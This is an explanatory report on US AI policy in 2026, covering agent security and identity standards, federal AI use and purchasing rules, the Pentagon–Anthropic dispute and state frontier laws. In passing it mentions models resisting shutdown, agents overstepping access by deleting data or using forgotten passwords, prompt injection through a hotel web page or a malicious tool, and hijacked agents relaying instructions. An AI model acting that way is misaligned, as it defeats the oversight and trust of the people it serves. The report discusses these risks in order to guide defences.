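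In its comment, Anthropic called CAISI's questions urgent. Anthropic and Microsoft also argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an agent causes harm while using permissions it legitimately holds. A security team that looks only for break-ins could miss such cases.

#### Where they disagreed

The sharpest disagreement was over how demanding the guidance should be. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket" rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer (CCIA (2026)). Other trade associations also asked for voluntary, flexible guidance.

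Researchers at Princeton proposed formal tests of reliability. They argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work correctly 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, which today's agents do not achieve. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% reliability and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted CAISI to also address deeper questions of trustworthiness. It cited Palisade Research's work on models that resist being shut down, and argued that people and businesses would adopt agents more readily once these problems were solved. The trade association also based its argument on adoption but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

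Both can be right about different agents. Strict tests would waste money on an assistant that arranges meetings but would be reasonable for one that controls a power station. Several companies suggested a similar approach, with more human approval where the stakes are higher. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking. Someone must still decide which agents are high-risk, and a voluntary guideline lets each company decide that for itself.

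Respondents differed on technical points too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted companies to run agents in *virtual machines*, simulated computers with their own operating systems. Many companies instead use *containers*, which are lighter but share the core of the host's operating system. An agent that breaks through that core could reach everything else on the machine.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, criticised CAISI's questions. It called identity an "underexamined dimension" of agent security and argued that nobody could answer them properly without considering how agents prove who they are. NIST had put most of that subject into the separate NCCoE project.

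### How a service recognises an agent

Suppose Priya asks her employer's AI booking agent to arrange a trip to Denver for less than $900. The agent contacts a travel service that the company uses. Before accepting a booking, the service needs to establish which agent is making the request, whom it acts for, what it is allowed to do and who is responsible for the result.

Many people avoid the problem by giving the agent their own password, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. The travel service can then identify only Priya, so the company cannot easily prove whether she or the software booked a wrong flight. An *API key*, a code that programs use in place of a password, is not much better, because it shows only that the caller has the key, and people often leave keys in files that many others can read.

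An agent's identity shows only which program is calling. The same booking agent may work for 2,000 employees, so the service also needs evidence that this request came from Priya.

The agent should have narrower permissions than Priya. She can change her bank details in the company's systems, but the agent does not need to. NIST warns that agents with broad access can be riskier than people because they quickly try many ways to reach a goal. An agent might delete a whole dataset, or find a forgotten password and use it to gain more access.

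To establish who is responsible for a booking, the company needs a record linking the booking to both the agent and Priya's request. The record can show whether she gave the wrong date or the agent misread the right one. Who pays for the mistake depends on contracts and the law.

Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of their own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

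### Applying existing standards to a travel booking

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to solve as much of this as possible with standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software. They do not discuss travel, but their approach could work like this for Priya's trip:

1. The company registers the booking agent. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, creates the agent's accounts and deletes them when the company retires it.
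2. The agent proves which program it is. Under a framework called SPIFFE, the company's infrastructure checks the running program and issues it a cryptographic identity, rather like a staff badge.
3. Priya signs in. OpenID Connect, which is behind many "sign in with" buttons on websites, provides a signed statement of who she is.
4. The company's authorisation server issues an *access token*, a digital pass that lets this agent act for Priya. It uses OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password.
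5. The travel service checks the token and the company's rules. A standard called Next Generation Access Control could express a rule that only managers may fly business class.
6. Both systems log the booking under the agent's identity and Priya's.

Traditional OAuth permissions can be as broad as "book travel", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets them specify the destination, dates and price limit. Many OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, meaning that anyone who steals one can use it. Another extension, DPoP, ties the token to a secret key, so a thief would need both.

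On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are not specifically about agents, but they are among the most useful finished documents for anyone deploying one.

#### What permissions cannot prevent

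If the agent reads a hotel's web page that contains a hidden instruction to book the most expensive room, Priya's price limit keeps the loss below $900. But the travel service would still accept an $850 booking at a bad hotel, because it is within the limit. Identity and permissions limit the harm a hijacked agent can do without ensuring that it chooses well.

A reader commented on NIST's blog post that when an agent switches tools or passes work to another agent partway through a task, the result can be something the user never wanted, even if every identity and permission along the way is valid.

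Asking Priya to approve each step may not protect her well, because people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending employees login requests until someone accepts one. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans," which let the user approve a whole plan in advance. Priya could approve the itinerary and the total price once, which would probably protect her better than answering 20 small questions.

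The minimum permissions are also hard to decide in advance. If a storm closes Denver's airport, the agent may need to book a train or a second hotel night, and a very narrow token would leave Priya stranded. Booth and colleagues ask how to set such limits when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Existing standards do not resolve this problem.

#### The agents left out of the project

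The NCCoE project covers agents that an organisation runs in its own systems, where it can control and observe them. Its three possible examples are agents that help office staff, agents that respond to security problems and agents that write and deploy software. For now it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

An airline therefore gets little help when a stranger's personal agent makes a booking on its public website. The airline did not issue the agent's identity and may not realise that the customer is software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases. Starting with the easier problem is reasonable, although consumers will mostly encounter this harder one.

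Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper received over 600 formal responses. That is far more than the request on agent security received, although the two counts may not use the same method. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

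The NCCoE has not yet produced its main output. It intends to build a working example in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a guide to it. According to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE was still seeking comments in November, partly to decide whether a demonstration was the best approach.

### Protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other

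A *protocol* is an agreed format for messages between computer systems. Without one, a developer has to write a separate connection between each agent and each tool. For 20 agents and 50 tools, that could mean 1,000 connections. If everyone uses the same protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one connection, or 70 in all.

The best-known protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The travel service would run a small program that lists its functions, such as searching for flights, and the information each one needs. The booking agent would read the list, and its model would choose a function. The agent's software would then send the request and pass the answer back to the model. MCP fits well with NIST's plan because it uses OAuth to authorise access.

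A shared protocol can also make attacks easier to spread. A tool's output becomes part of the model's input, so a malicious tool could include instructions to hijack the agent. MCP also lets a tool request more information from the user during a task. A travel service could use this to ask Priya whether she wants an aisle seat, but a dishonest service could ask for her password. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to use the feature for sensitive information, but a malicious developer can ignore it.

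Other protocols connect agents to each other. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent can publish a description of its abilities, and other agents can send it tasks and follow its progress. Priya's booking agent could ask a hotel chain's agent to find a room and wait for an offer.

When an agent delegates part of a task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If a booking agent has $900 to spend and has set aside $400 for the hotel, it should give the hotel's agent authority for $400 and nothing else. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry such limits along a chain of agents. The NCCoE's concept paper lists MCP among the standards it might use and mentions no protocol between agents, although the NCCoE invited suggestions.

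### Listening sessions in health care, finance and education

CAISI planned online listening sessions for April 2026 on what keeps organisations in health care, finance and education from adopting AI, with a focus on agents. To take part, organisations had to apply by 20 March and describe their relevant experience, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Asking about experience probably made the discussions more useful, but it also favoured organisations that had already tried agents over those that had found them too risky or expensive.

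The sectors are well chosen because an agent's mistakes in each can seriously affect people who never agreed to use one. A hospital's agent might handle medical records, a bank's might move money, and a school's might have access to information about children. General advice on permissions would help all three, but each also has its own privacy rules and old computer systems that may not support modern tokens.

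In May, CAISI was developing a tool for consulting these communities, according to GovCIO Media. CAISI's Stevie Bergman said that NIST could support the sectors with pilots and evaluations, then publish papers and guidelines based on what it learned. CAISI does not appear to have published findings from the April sessions.

### Overlays for single agents and groups of agents

NIST plans to cover single-agent and multi-agent systems separately in its control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. The distinction is useful because a security team mainly has to control which tools and data a single agent can reach, but with several agents it also has to control which requests the agents may send each other. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks a weak agent could use it to send instructions to one with more access.

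Neither overlay was available by late October, and NIST had outlined only the one for predictive AI. Agent-specific overlays and profiles were among the most frequent requests in response to CAISI's questions in March. NIST had proposed such overlays in August 2025 and still has not delivered them.

### Whether voluntary standards can keep pace

Industry has moved faster than NIST. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), on 20 March, two weeks before NIST's comment period on the subject closed. In September Nvidia announced a platform that controls agents' identity, authority and access, with optional monitoring in hardware (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). Many companies will have chosen their products by the time the NCCoE publishes its guide.

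Delays do less harm in agent identity standards than in model testing. A test of hacking ability can become outdated within months, but the rule that an agent should have its own identity and a short-lived token applies whichever model it uses. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and is still the basis of the new work. The NCCoE has stopped relying on fixed comment periods for this project and now releases material as it is ready, which should reduce delays.

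The bigger problem is that organisations do not follow existing standards. Security experts have warned against shared passwords and permanent keys for decades, and NIST's August blog post mostly applies those warnings to agents. People ignore them because sharing a password gets an agent working in minutes. NIST writes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", but it cannot make software companies build products that way. Customers and regulators could insist on it, and finished guidance would define what they should require.

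Written standards also do not show whether a particular agent is secure. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs said that standards alone would not prevent abuse and that testing under simulated attack had to develop alongside them. His company sells such tests, but CAISI's own hijacking experiments support his view.

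### Whether industry leadership favours incumbents

Large companies have advantages in an industry-led process because they can pay staff to attend standards meetings for years and they know which designs suit their products. Many proposals to NIST match what the proposer sells. GoDaddy, which registers domain names, suggested a naming system for agents based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Smaller firms also have products that could benefit from the resulting standards, including the security technology company Pindrop (2026) and the wallet developer SpruceID (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026).

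A proposal can be sound even when the company making it stands to profit. NIST itself agrees with Okta that agents need their own identities, and companies that sell identity systems know a great deal about how those systems fail. But other participants should check whether a proposal would work equally well with a competitor's product.

ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance would shut out small developers if it assumed everyone had the computing resources of the largest cloud companies. Constant monitoring of every agent, for example, is a modest expense for Amazon but might cost a five-person company more than the agent earns. If large customers demanded such monitoring from all suppliers, the voluntary standard would become a barrier to entry.

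Open protocols have the opposite effect. A small travel company that supports MCP can offer its service to any agent that uses the protocol, without negotiating with each developer. Anthropic has also handed control of MCP, and Google control of Agent2Agent, to foundations under the Linux Foundation. This makes it harder for either company to change the rules for its own benefit, although large firms still supply much of the staff and money.

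The risk of favouring incumbents is greater in identity than in message formats, which anyone can copy, because a registry of trusted agents needs an operator that could charge high fees or refuse competitors. NIST could reduce this risk by including a small company's agent in its demonstration and building at least one version entirely from open-source software. The concept paper specifies only that the technology will be commercially available, so NIST could do both.

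## Rules for the government's own use and purchase of AI

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), both dated 3 April 2025, contain the main rules for the government's own AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

### The two memoranda of April 2025

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he did not undo what agencies had already done under it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued memoranda on AI use and purchase under Biden, and these stayed in force until OMB replaced them in April. The replacements kept much of their structure, including chief AI officers, yearly inventories and extra precautions for riskier uses. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate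 instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

Much of OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum on use, urges agencies to adopt AI faster. Its strictest rules apply only to *high-impact* AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights; access to housing, credit or government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

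Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, which have separate policies. The newest of these, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and requires agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have replaced either memorandum, but later documents affect how agencies apply them. OMB added rules on ideological bias in December 2025, the government's personnel office narrowed the high-impact category for hiring in August 2026, and a new contract clause took effect in October.

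### One high-impact system from proposal to shutdown

Suppose an agency that pays benefits wants software to flag claims that look fraudulent and hold the payments until someone checks them. OMB presumes that AI used in any of 15 categories is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision, and one of those categories includes fraud detection in government services. Officials who think their system is an exception must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them at any time. Officials at the benefits agency would have a weak case because the software itself would stop the payments.

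The agency must then test the software in a way that reflects real use. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 yearly claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. It will hold 900 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones. The vendor could truthfully call the product 98% accurate, yet more than two-thirds of the people whose payments stop would have done nothing wrong. An agency without access to the underlying model can still measure these error rates by running old claims through the software.

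The agency then completes an impact assessment, which covers the software's purpose, expected benefits and costs, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file, but the reviewer cannot block the launch. The official who accepts the risk signs the assessment. OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. Such a person knows the work but also has a reason to want the software launched.

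Staff who use the software need training to interpret its flags, and the agency must provide suitable human oversight. Claimants should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". One or two full-time caseworkers could check all 2,880 flagged claims a year if each took an hour. The agency must keep testing the software after launch because fraudsters change their methods and vendors change their models.

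| Step | Who decides or signs | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a presumed high-impact use is an exception | Agency official, with written notice to the chief AI officer | Summary and justification |
| Testing before use | No named signatory | Nothing specific |
| Impact assessment | Independent reviewer comments, then the official accepting the risk signs | Nothing specific |
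| Limited pilot without the full precautions | Chief AI officer certifies | Nothing specific |
| Waiver of a required practice | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Summary and justification |
| Monitoring and shutdown | No named signatory | Nothing specific |

The chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

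Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. OMB can ask for the records, but its memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps a non-compliant system running. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who lost a payment would have to rely on other law. The publication rules let the agency withhold the fraud software's error rate and impact assessment, which outsiders need most.

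### The meaning of "principal basis"

Agencies can skip these precautions for any system they decide is not high-impact. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact. Its examples of uses that are not high-impact include evaluating applicants and reviewing their files before a job offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

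The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to how they treat applicant evaluations. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some will probably strongly influence who gets the job, even if a person makes the final choice.

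The objection is strongest for applicants whose files no person reviews. If software ranks 1,000 applications and a manager carefully reads only the top 20, the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 980. OPM's condition would exclude this case if agencies read it strictly, but an official who reviewed all 1,000 files would save little time by using the software. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening when AI is a principal basis for the decision, and its memorandum allows that label with or without human oversight.

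A footnote in M-25-22 makes the definition less clear by summarising high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing office that relied on the footnote would apply a narrower test than the one in OMB's main definition.

### What the inventories show

Most agencies have to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so public totals leave out some of the most sensitive uses.

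The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 11 agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The counts reflect disclosure as well as use, because an agency that searches its offices more carefully will report more systems. A chatbot used by 50,000 employees also counts the same as a small laboratory tool.

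FedScoop reports that in the most recent inventories, agencies often concluded that a tool was not high-impact if it did not make decisions directly. OPM's advice therefore spreads an interpretation that many agencies already used.

The Government Accountability Office published its figures about eight months before the deadline for the high-impact practices, so they cannot show whether agencies complied. An auditor could learn more by sampling systems that agencies had classified as not high-impact and checking how often officials rejected each system's recommendations. If officials almost never did, the claim that they had reviewed each case independently would be hard to believe.

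### Buying AI under M-25-22

OMB's purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts that agencies solicited since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Agencies must decide early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses, and test the products on offer as far as practicable. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data itself. The data must resemble what the product will handle in real use, and the vendor must not have access to it. For the fraud software, this data could be past claims whose outcomes investigators already know.

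Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must allow regular monitoring and make it affordable to switch suppliers, for instance by letting the agency take its data and models when it leaves. Federal policy is also to maximise the use of American-made AI.

M-25-22 is weaker on changes after the sale. OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features, and encourages them to require new versions to meet performance standards before the vendor installs them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, has since written a contract clause that goes further. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the clause as a *deviation*, a departure from the normal purchasing regulations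 that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested.

The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and the buyer's own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the same structure to private buyers, because notice alone does not tell a customer whether the replacement works. If an update raised the fraud software's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the software would stop payments to almost 2,000 more honest people a year. With a test period, the agency could discover this before the old model was withdrawn.

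Suppliers had objected to earlier drafts. In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the terms on "unbiased AI" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Some commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

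Agencies can also use AI to evaluate bids, and no federal acquisition rule governs how they do so. Industry and legal experts have asked the council that writes the purchasing regulations to set standards, as Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports. OMB's 15 presumed high-impact categories do not mention contract awards, so a company could lose a bid partly because of software that the agency had never tested for that purpose.

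### The "unbiased AI" rules

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers *large language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets two principles for the models that agencies buy:

- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
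- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

OMB turned the order into contract rules on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

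Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model, its data or the system around it. Agencies can ask for more, such as the standing instructions a developer gives its model, the topics its filters block and the results of its bias tests. They can also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with the rules of governments other than the federal one, which would include state AI laws. OMB advises agencies not to demand a model's weights.

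Agencies should make compliance with these requirements material to payment. An agency can then end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Free open-source models are exempt, but OMB expects agencies to check them before use.

#### How an agency could check

OMB sets no pass mark and provides no test questions. It mentions *prompt pairs*, in which a tester makes the same request from two political sides. An agency could, for example, ask a model for 200 short speeches in favour of various policies and 200 against them, then compare refusals, length and tone.

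Suppose the model refuses 12 requests from the conservative side and three from the progressive side, each in a different pair. If it were equally likely to refuse either side, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The agency would have good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation. But the neutrality rule concerns what developers do intentionally, and the model's answers alone cannot prove intent.

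Equal treatment is also the wrong test for factual questions, because a model that gave equal support to a true claim and a false one would look neutral but be inaccurate. Testers need a separate set of questions with well-established answers, and someone has to choose those questions.

#### Whether the test is political

Critics have reason to call the rules political, since the order's title names one side's supposed bias as the problem. Terms such as "ideological dogmas" have no technical definition, so officials could treat an accurate but unwelcome answer as a violation. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts might adjust its model to please whoever is in office.

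The administration replies that the rules increase trust in government AI, as OMB director Russell Vought put it in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The wording of the principles partly supports this, since they apply to bias in any direction, and a civil servant of either party has good reason to want a research tool whose answers are not slanted. M-26-04 mostly requires disclosure, and vendors can offer different models to other customers.

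The text is more neutral than its title, but its safeguards against political use are weak. Nobody outside the agency has to approve a finding of bias. A published test with fixed questions would protect vendors better than the current case-by-case judgement. Hickok (2026) instead criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. In practice, a vendor may satisfy most agencies with documents it already publishes.

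### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The largest conflict over contract terms was about a supplier's limits on the government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

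On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The department has a strong argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool. A commander also cannot easily plan a mission around software whose supplier may object to it. But a term allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. OMB's high-impact rules do not cover national security systems, and the department can change its own directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms added a limit that officials could not remove by themselves.

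#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)) and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026)). Besides cancelling a contract, the government had ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)).

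A month later, on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Anthropic in a case about a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The panel voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, whether the department or its contractors had put it there.

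On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

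The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, so the exclusion stands for now. Together, the rulings seem to let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including parts that contractors supply, but bar it from punishing those contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

#### Purchasing as a form of control

The government can act quickly as a buyer. In this dispute, the removal order came ten days after Hegseth's demand, and he needed no new statute. A supply-chain label also puts more pressure on a supplier than a lost sale does, because contractors may drop the supplier from all their products to protect their government work.

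But the department did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. A purchaser can refuse to buy a product, but it cannot force its terms on a company that can afford to lose the business. The exclusion also had a drawback for the government, since the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

The government can use its purchasing power for or against safety. OMB uses it to make vendors accept independent tests, and Hegseth used it to try to remove a vendor's restrictions. A later administration could reverse either policy without asking Congress. Suppliers therefore have reason to worry about the appeals ruling even if they think Anthropic's limits were unwise, because the government may next object to one of their own limits.

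### Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work

In a report dated 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the spread of these models among American companies a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using them.

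Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A contractor can also run one on its own computers without sending data to China. But the model itself could still contain a hidden backdoor, write insecure code or repeat propaganda. CAISI's evaluations have found censorship and weak safeguards in several Chinese models, but the results vary by model, and a ban based on origin would ignore those differences.

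There is still a case for banning models by origin. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and prove that they contain no backdoor, and an agency cannot test every model its contractors use. A ban is easy to state, and an agency can apply it without first finding a flaw. It makes the most sense for software that controls infrastructure or handles sensitive data, and much less sense for a contractor's tool that drafts marketing text.

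A ban on Chinese models would be harder to enforce than the recommendation suggests. A company can retrain a Chinese model, rename it and sell it as part of a larger American product, and the agency may never learn where the weights came from. Current disclosure rules leave gaps. OMB lists training outside the United States only among the optional questions for vendors and exempts free open-source models from its bias rules, and neither of its purchasing memoranda covers AI that a contractor uses incidentally. A workable ban would have to require disclosure of the base model and define how much retraining makes a Chinese model American.

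The recommendation is not yet binding, but Congress could enact it or the administration could write it into purchasing rules. The Defense Department may be able to act without either step, because the appeals court has accepted its use of the 2018 supply-chain law against an American model.

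## Binding law: existing regulators, state laws and bills in Congress

Purchasing rules apply only to companies that sell to the government. Everyone else who builds or uses AI must follow state laws, a few of which apply directly to frontier developers, and federal statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Trump administration has been trying to weaken the state laws since December 2025. By early December 2026, it had apparently not won a court ruling against any of them, and Congress had not passed a law to replace them.

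### Older federal laws applied to AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In August 2025 it used that power against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests found the tool only 53% accurate, and its final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case concerned whether the product performed as advertised, so the commission did not have to decide how accurate an AI detector should be.

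Section 5 enforcement is slow because the FTC usually acts after customers have bought the product. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. Its priorities change with its leaders. In December 2025, it cited the AI Action Plan when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices investment markets, has used its anti-fraud powers in a similar way. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers completed them by hand. The commission did not need a rule on AI because securities law bans false statements to investors about anything important to their decision.

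The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger power, because companies need its permission to sell many kinds of medical device. That system suits devices whose design stays the same, but developers often retrain AI models. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve *predetermined change control plans*, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. It can give the FDA a plan that describes the changes, how it will test each one and what result would stop an update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change needs another review. The FDA can also leave more AI products outside its review, as it did in January 2026 when it relaxed its guidance on software that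 advises doctors.

The Justice Department can prosecute anyone who uses AI to commit an existing crime. In November 2026 it set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

These laws work best against a false claim, a defective product or an ordinary crime. They do little about a developer that trains a dangerous model, describes it honestly and uses it only inside the company. That developer hasn't deceived customers or sold a medical device, so none of the three regulators would have an obvious case. California and New York wrote their frontier laws partly to fill this gap.

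### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The law is about *catastrophic risk*, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A large developer has to:

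- publish a framework for measuring and reducing these risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators had
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for doing so

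SB 53 does not let California officials approve or block a model, and each company sets its own risk thresholds. But once a company publishes its framework, breaking it violates state law, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the White House accord of September 2026 makes voluntary promises enforceable in this way.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect a year after California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to California's.

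| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

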